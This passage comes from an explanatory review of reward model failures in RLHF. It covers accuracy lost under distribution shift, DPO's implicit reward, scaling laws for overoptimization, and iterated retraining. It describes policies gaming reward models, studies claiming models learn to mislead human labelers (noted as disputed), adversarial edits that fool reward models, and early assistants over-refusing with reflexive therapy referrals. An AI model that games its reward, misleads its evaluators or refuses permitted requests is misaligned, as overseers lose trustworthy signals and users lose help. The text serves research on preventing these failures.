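| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" comments on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 93% | 22% |
| Rejected code appended after correct code, and vice versa | 93% | 15% |

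Surprisingly, typos reduce accuracy far less than fluent paraphrases do. This may be because paraphrasing can even out real differences in writing quality, and Wu and colleagues could not strictly guarantee that it preserved meaning. Swapping answer formats is a cleaner test. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, so the 22 points of accuracy lost had come from the formatting.

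The code edits are deliberately adversarial, but a policy could learn to write flattering comments on its own. Tuning to the leaderboard doesn't fully explain the losses, because an ordinary reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on another dataset also lost between 9 and 21 points, depending on the part of the benchmark. The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

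*Generalization Analogies* (2023) found a similar pattern across 69 distribution shifts. Reward models built on LLaMA handled extreme changes of subject well, but often failed on tests designed to catch specific mistakes. For instance, an offer of "$100" for answering incorrectly often misled them. This was partly because they tended to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability, which works on many subjects but is not the same as judging whether an answer follows the instruction. Several techniques improved on ordinary fine-tuning but still did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on 6 of 15 probing tests.

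### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives each answer an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely training has made that answer. This reward can be used to rank answers, as a reward model's scores are. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the implicit reward and explicit reward models both averaged about 77% accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar datasets, accuracy fell to 63.5% for the implicit reward and 66.3% for the explicit models. The explicit model was more accurate in just over half of the familiar tests and in more than 90% of the unfamiliar ones.

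The implicit reward sometimes did better. After training on Arena, for example, it scored 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit reward model. Zhou and Li found a larger gap in favor of the explicit reward model between two versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. On their benchmark, the explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO version 55.4%.

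Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, report a far worse failure for DPO. They trained each model on one of five datasets, then tested it on other datasets about the same general subject and on related parts of RewardBench. DPO's average accuracy for each base model was between 42% and 61%, but individual results ranged from 14% to 76%. The paper describes nearly all of these results as close to 50% and interprets them as a complete loss of the ability to model unfamiliar data. On the RewardBench tests, where DPO's lowest results occurred, standard reward models scored between 59% and 95%.

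Guessing would be right about half the time. At 14% accuracy, the implicit reward still distinguished the answers, but it preferred the wrong one six times out of seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that it favors answers in the policy's own style and becomes unreliable when answers are unusually short or long, or use different words. The style preference could explain why it favored the wrong answers, if those answers matched the policy's style better.

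A reversal this strong isn't typical of DPO. When Lin and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, their implicit reward scored 65.6% on RewardBench's easier chat questions, compared with 89.3% for the explicit model. Liu and colleagues' DPO models, trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, scored 14% to 19% on the same questions. The two groups used different base models, amounts of data and training settings, and neither isolated the cause. Both found that explicit reward models usually transfer better, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

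### What the percentage leaves out

Random guessing would be right on half of all pairs, so these losses are larger relative to what the model learned than the raw points suggest. The 6.6 points lost on translated answers were about 30% of the model's margin over chance, and the 10 points lost between datasets were nearly 40%.

Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, while optimization concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model orders 99 of 100 answers correctly but ranks the worst one first. It misranks 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%, yet best-of-100 sampling would choose the worst answer. A model that ranks the best answer first and orders the rest at random would have an accuracy of about 51%, but best-of-100 sampling would choose the best answer.

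*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to actual use by asking for the best of several answers. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users, and for most items the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but this drop doesn't measure accuracy lost to distribution shift. Random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%, and a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer out of four only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The researchers also didn't control the training data of the existing models they tested, so nobody can say how unfamiliar the questions were to each one.

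### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Lin and colleagues found that, in one case, the reward model that transferred less well also improved the policy less. They had a policy write eight answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. After two rounds with an explicit reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. With the implicit reward, which had transferred less well, it rose only to 11.1%.

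Malik and colleagues tested the connection on a larger scale. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from a version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on demonstrations. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly, at 0.87, with the quality of the chosen answers on seven other benchmarks. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and measured it on nine tasks, where it had started at 54.1. Five of the runs illustrate the result:

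| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, deliberately made bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO training with it hardly improved the policy. A model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark produced nearly the best policy. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy quality is about 0.7, but it drops to about −0.7 without the three deliberately poor reward models. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it did not usefully rank the decent ones.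 The researchers chose the models to cover particular cases, so neither correlation should be taken as a general rule.

The bad results came from two mismatches. Performance dropped most when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, and less when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that the first drop persisted with a lower KL penalty, but they don't establish why it happens. The Llama-based reward model's best-of-16 score shows that it was very good at ranking the starting policy's answers, so the problem is probably the size of its scores or its ranking of the new answers that PPO produced.

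Those are also the main reasons best-of-n and policy training can give different results. Best-of-n selects from an unchanged policy's answers, which keeps the response shift small. It also uses only the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 would not affect accuracy or best-of-n, but training with a fixed KL penalty would then barely change the policy. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread of scores across a policy's answers affects RLHF separately from accuracy.

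Other studies also find that the connection is unreliable:

- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a positive relationship between accuracy and policy quality, but it can weaken when the test prompts differ from those on which the policy is used.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse RLHF results.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the largest reward model gave the best results, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always produce a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.
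- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy under two judges with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other got much worse.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models that judge answers immediately with ones that reason first. The reasoning judges did better on static tests, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the immediate judges produced the better policy, as measured by a gold reward model. The reasoning judges may have handled the policy's changing answers less well. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the gold model's scoring may also shift on new inputs.

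Some researchers are trying to find better predictors of the trained policy's performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally harmful, although some do no damage to training and a few help it. Its alternative measures weight errors by their likely harm. They usually predict performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

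The most direct check is to measure the reward model on the policy's own answers during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with questions whose answer key the reward model never saw. The researchers calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it as the reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat. A frozen reward model can therefore stay reliable while the policy changes, at least with a small policy and questions that have definite answers.

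## What happens when a policy is trained against a failing reward model?

The policy usually gets better at first and then worse, while the reward model's scores keep rising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed this by training policies against one fixed reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. This is a collapse by the definition used here, because the policy had moved to summaries that the reward model ranked in the wrong order.

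### Why the highest-scoring answers are overrated

Even a reward model whose errors average out to zero will overrate the answers that optimization selects. An answer can score highest in a large sample because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually for both reasons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate what the item is worth.

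Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for a simple case. The score is the true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true quality of an answer that scores s points above average is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected fraction of a top answer's above-average score that comes from quality is 0.8. The top answer out of 16 scores about 1.97 points above average, with 1.58 from quality and 0.39 from error. The top answer out of 1,000 scores about 3.62 points above average, with 2.90 from quality and 0.72 from error.

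Optimization therefore raises true quality, but by less than the scores predict, and the gap grows with n. Independent errors like these can't explain summaries that got worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an even more harmless case, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n does no damage however large n is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that some errors make true reward rise faster than training on the true reward itself would.

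### When optimization makes answers worse

Quality declines only if the errors are larger or more common among the highest-scoring answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how little this takes. It studies problems with definite right answers and treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

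Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normally distributed. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In a small sample the averages matter most, so best-of-n usually picks a correct answer. In a large sample the spread matters most, because the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The wrong answers catch up at about

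n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, this happens at about n = 260 when σ_w is 1.3 and at about n = 23 when σ_w is 1.4. The reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish them.

Real reward models often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six high-ranking reward models from RewardBench 2 to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As n grew, best-of-n became less accurate in some settings and kept improving or levelled off in others.

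*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for policies trained with a KL penalty. In its model, true reward is uniformly distributed over the reference policy's answers, and the reward model reverses the order of the answers in one region. A reward model that reverses the best half of the answers ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and so does one that reverses the worst half. According to the paper's formula, training against the first raises the policy's win rate against the reference policy from 50% to about 63% at 0.6 nats of KL divergence, but the win rate falls back to 51% by 3.6 nats. Training against the second gives a win rate of 99% at 3.6 nats.

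The effect also depends on the optimization method. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers three answers with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious cue partly misleads the reward model, which scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the first two correctly but puts the worst one narrowly on top. Suppose this rare answer makes up 1% of what the reference policy writes. Best-of-n outputs it whenever it appears in the sample, which is 15% of the time for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. A policy trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 would be almost unaffected, because a lead of 0.02 increases the bad answer's weight relative to the best one by a factor of only 1.2.

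Rising and then falling is therefore only one possible outcome. Khalaf and colleagues list three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve in their gold-model simulation, mostly with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They describe the gold score, relative to that of the starting policy, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

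- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers found both forms by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning form probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

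To see what the second form implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. These values are only an illustration.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the KL divergence is e³, or about 20. It falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is e⁵, or about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. Stopping at a fifth of the ideal KL divergence loses 19% of the peak gain, while training to five times the ideal loses 56%.

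Best-of-n is harder to optimize that far. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, its gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. In practice, the compute needed for sampling prevents the worst outcomes.

Larger reward models did better. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, α for reinforcement learning stayed nearly constant across reward model sizes while β fell smoothly. A small change in β has a large effect because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

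More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it.

In this experiment, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only those two sizes, and both are tiny by current standards.

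At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. Policies trained with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty made them stop earlier along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Stopping earlier is still useful to a developer who can't tell where the gold score peaks.

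Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

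Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Independent errors reduce the initial slope, α, because part of the optimization goes into selecting overrated answers. They attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to out-of-distribution failures, such as rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since the experiment didn't separate the two kinds of error.

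### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A policy with a small budget can't use everything the reward model has learned, while one with a large budget uses all of it and has nothing more to draw on.

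The argument assumes a simplified world with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt. Whoever chooses the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards or which prompts will come up.

A KL budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, which suggests a gain of about σ√(2K). The proof that this is the limit uses an entropy inequality and covers every policy within the budget. It shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

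The data limit follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could only choose the best of about 2pM, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

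Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. For large M and K, picking the best relevant answer from that ranking achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. The same holds if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favouring the better answer.

The ceiling rises slowly with more data because it depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 increases log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. The increase is larger if few of the compared answers are relevant to any given prompt. With p at 0.01, the full formula gives 37%. The useful KL budget, which should be about log(pM), grows by only 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

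Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model built on Llama, and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The full dataset had 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of 1,000 prompts from real users, and the smallest dataset had 600. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

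They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten reward models of each kind. These are the shares of variation explained (R²) by best-of-n fits for the smallest reward model, trained on noiseless labels:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons when both are fitted to the endpoints. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger reward models. For the smallest one, the difference isn't significant, and with noisy labels log M fits very slightly better. Because of the free constant a, a real hundredfold increase in data also needn't produce exactly the 22% calculated above.

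A bigger gap between the theory and the experiment is that the theory assumes comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset. Every test prompt in the experiment was new, so almost none of the test answers had appeared in a comparison, and the theory taken literally would predict no gain. The reward models did well because similar answers tend to have similar rewards, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this kind of generalization. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason given in the proof.

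### A new reading of the original curves

The new result explains part of what Gao and colleagues observed. Their gold scores first rose roughly in proportion to √KL, as the KL limit predicts. Most of their experiments varied the size of the reward model and kept the data fixed, so the point where the curve bends looked like a property of the reward model. According to Aouad and colleagues, a bend is unavoidable once K exceeds log(pM). For 90,000 comparisons, log M is 11.4 nats. A larger reward model can use those comparisons better but can't extract information they don't contain.

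The theory predicts only that the gain will stop growing, though, not that it will fall. The ideal reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected reward given the data. Unfamiliar answers all get the average score, so optimizing harder against this model doesn't make the policy worse. A trained reward model instead scores some unfamiliar answers too high. On this reading, the gain flattens because the reward model lacks information, then falls because the model is overconfident on out-of-distribution answers. More comparisons raise the maximum gain slowly, but a reward model that was less confident on unfamiliar answers could avoid much of the decline without more data.

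The budget of log(pM) nats doesn't carry over directly to PPO, which uses a good deal of KL divergence on changes that don't affect the reward. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy, but did not train any policies.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has this problem too, even though it never queries a reward model on the policy's new answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting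 summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, most models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either of the two original formulas.

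The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so increasing the size of one increases the size of the other.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss constraining the policy too little. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data consist of two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is lowest when the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's is the same for A and B. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives nearly all of its probability to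 C, which appears in neither comparison, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. They also trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy problem, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Length is one of the features involved, but a version of DPO that penalizes length still overoptimized. The accuracy of the implicit reward didn't help detect the decline, since it had no visible relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

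### What a gold model leaves out

In these simulations, whatever the gold reward model prefers counts as better by definition, so a policy can exploit the proxy's errors but can't mislead the gold model. People, however, can be misled. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people really want.

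Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the mismatch between human approval and correctness. They gave people three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage and ten minutes to judge programs, then compared the verdicts with the correct ones. After the policy was trained against a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, people approved of its answers to the passage questions 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. For programs, where the policy was rewarded for passing two easy tests, approval rose by 14.3 points. People also accepted wrong answers more often.

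These findings are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, but the other experiments remain unresolved. It remains plausible that RLHF teaches models to persuade labelers of false things, but the original study isn't reliable evidence that this happens, or of how often.

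The general shape of the curves has better support. In 2020, before any of the gold-model experiments, human labelers saw summaries improve and then deteriorate. Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that uses language models in place of human labelers, also found overoptimization both with real human feedback and in simulation. Reproducing it in simulation required noisy labels. Clean GPT-4 labels led to little or no overoptimization, so *AlpacaFarm* used a varied set of simulated annotators and flipped some labels at random.

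This suggests that simulations with perfectly consistent labels may make reward models look safer than they are. But Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimization without label noise. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of their labels, the gain still grew roughly as √(log M), though the fit was looser.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact numbers, because the gold model may also misjudge the answers of a policy that has drifted far. If it overrates them, people would see quality decline earlier than the curve suggests. If it underrates them, they would see the decline later. Finding out which is true would require people to judge those answers.

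The policies in these experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues caution that their scaling laws may not hold for policies that can.

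## Does updating the reward model during training solve the problem?

Updating the reward model reduces overoptimization, sometimes by a lot, but the most thorough study of repeated updates found that some always remained. The most direct approach is iterated RLHF, which collects new labels on the current policy's answers and trains the reward model on them. This brings those answers into the reward model's training distribution, at least until the policy changes again. The labels are slow and expensive to collect, so other methods update the reward model without them, but the evidence for those methods is weaker.

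### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

The idea of updating the reward model is as old as RLHF for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) included a version of the algorithm that keeps collecting samples during training and periodically retrains the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account, describing how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant.

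Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, which needed no new labels, they split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one of them. Early in training, both reward models gave the policy's answers similar scores. Later, the one the policy was training against gave higher scores than the other. The gap probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share errors. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues attributed the unreliability at high scores to a lack of data, since few answers in their comparisons were good enough to score that high.

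To address this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to all the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the new data, so they collected answers from several snapshots of the policy at once.

To check that the gain came from newer data rather than more data, they trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the original data, best-of-n answers and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Each policy's training prompts came from its reward model's comparisons, so different prompts may explain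 part of the advantage.

Fresh labels didn't make the reward model equally accurate on every kind of answer. The final model was 74% accurate on the original kind, 70% on best-of-n answers and 67% on answers from the iterated policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so unfamiliarity isn't the obvious explanation for the differences. Bai and colleagues suggest that better answers are harder to tell apart. If so, each round of iterated RLHF makes the next round's comparisons harder and its labels noisier.

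New labels also help only if the labeling task covers the answers that the policy should learn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, then picked the more harmful of two. Early policies learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the training data, where a flat refusal scored very well. More comparisons of the same kind would have helped little, because they never showed what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best answer instead of the worst.

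Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023, repeatedly collecting preference pairs and fine-tuning the reward model on them, according to *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Citing the Llama 2 report, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) say in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* that the reason was that a fixed reward model loses accuracy as responses shift. They add that keeping label quality high over a long period takes a lot of work. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise call iterated RLHF effective but expensive and time-consuming.

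### What four rounds achieve

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated the whole process, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results are averages over eight runs.

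The researchers varied three parts of the process:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round | Pooling was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average score of all rounds' models; their lowest score; one model with averaged weights | At 70 million parameters, combining models gave no significant gain |
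| Starting policy | Reference policy; latest policy; a blend of earlier weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance regardless of how the researchers handled the data. This held even when the reward model trained only on the latest round, which gave it no more comparisons than the first reward model had. Part of the improvement therefore came from newer answers rather than more labels.

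Pooling also has the advantage of giving the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The main experiments don't show how well a single round with 4,000 comparisons would have done. The amount of data may matter more than usual here, because reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance in the simulation by Gao and colleagues. The first round may therefore have been a very weak baseline.

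Starting each round from the latest policy worked badly. If the policy had overoptimized in one round, the next round started from that damaged policy. Its answers had also become less varied, so a better reward model had little to select from. The average gold score in these runs didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the reference policy avoided these problems but discarded what the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

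With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores of all rounds' models, or taking the lowest, worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. The blended starting point also worked better than it did with smaller reward models. Pooling all the data and restarting from the reference policy was still the most robust combination.

Most variants improved little after the third round. This is unsurprising for pooling, because the second round doubles the data but the fourth increases it by only a third, and the result of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. But variants with a fixed amount of data also showed diminishing returns, so this can't be the whole explanation.

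Some overoptimization remained in every variant. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions, because averages can hide large errors on the highest-scoring answers. The distributions grew more alike as the policy approached the answers in the reward model's training data. Once the policy moved past those answers, the distributions diverged again, most rapidly in the first round but also in the fourth. The procedure makes this likely, because each reward model learns from the previous policy's answers.

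### When the policy shapes its own reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the policy affects its own future rewards. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring this effect can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors or merely moves them elsewhere.

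Retraining can replace one error with another, as in the earlier length example. The one-parameter reward model trained on short answers scores longer ones higher, so the policy overshoots the 200 words that labelers prefer. When the model is retrained only on those long answers, it scores shorter ones higher, and the policy goes back to 50 words. With repeated retraining, the policy keeps alternating between answers that are too long and too short.

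Gauthier and colleagues treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing its answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. A policy that took this response into account would maximize the following reward, minus the usual KL penalty:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y), where I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y).

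Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on the answer, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the reward model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The influence function, I, is a vector that gives the direction and rate at which the retrained parameters would shift if the answer had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector ḡ gives how the average reward of the policy's answers would change as the parameters shift. The product of I and ḡ, the parameter-steering term, is the expected change in average reward after retraining if the policy wrote this answer more often. Ordinary policy training omits this term and uses only r(x, y).

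Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large model, so the researchers replace H with the identity matrix. They also count only the effect of training on an answer on that same answer's score. If the reward model learns from numerical ratings with a squared-error loss, and U(x, y) is the true reward, the term becomes

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖².

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds a term with weight γ to the reward, so the policy gets less reward for overscored answers and more for underscored ones. Suppose one answer is truly worth 0.1 but scores 0.9, while another correctly scores 0.5. If γ‖∇r‖² is 1 for both, the overscored answer gets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the other still gets 0.5, so the policy now favors the better answer.

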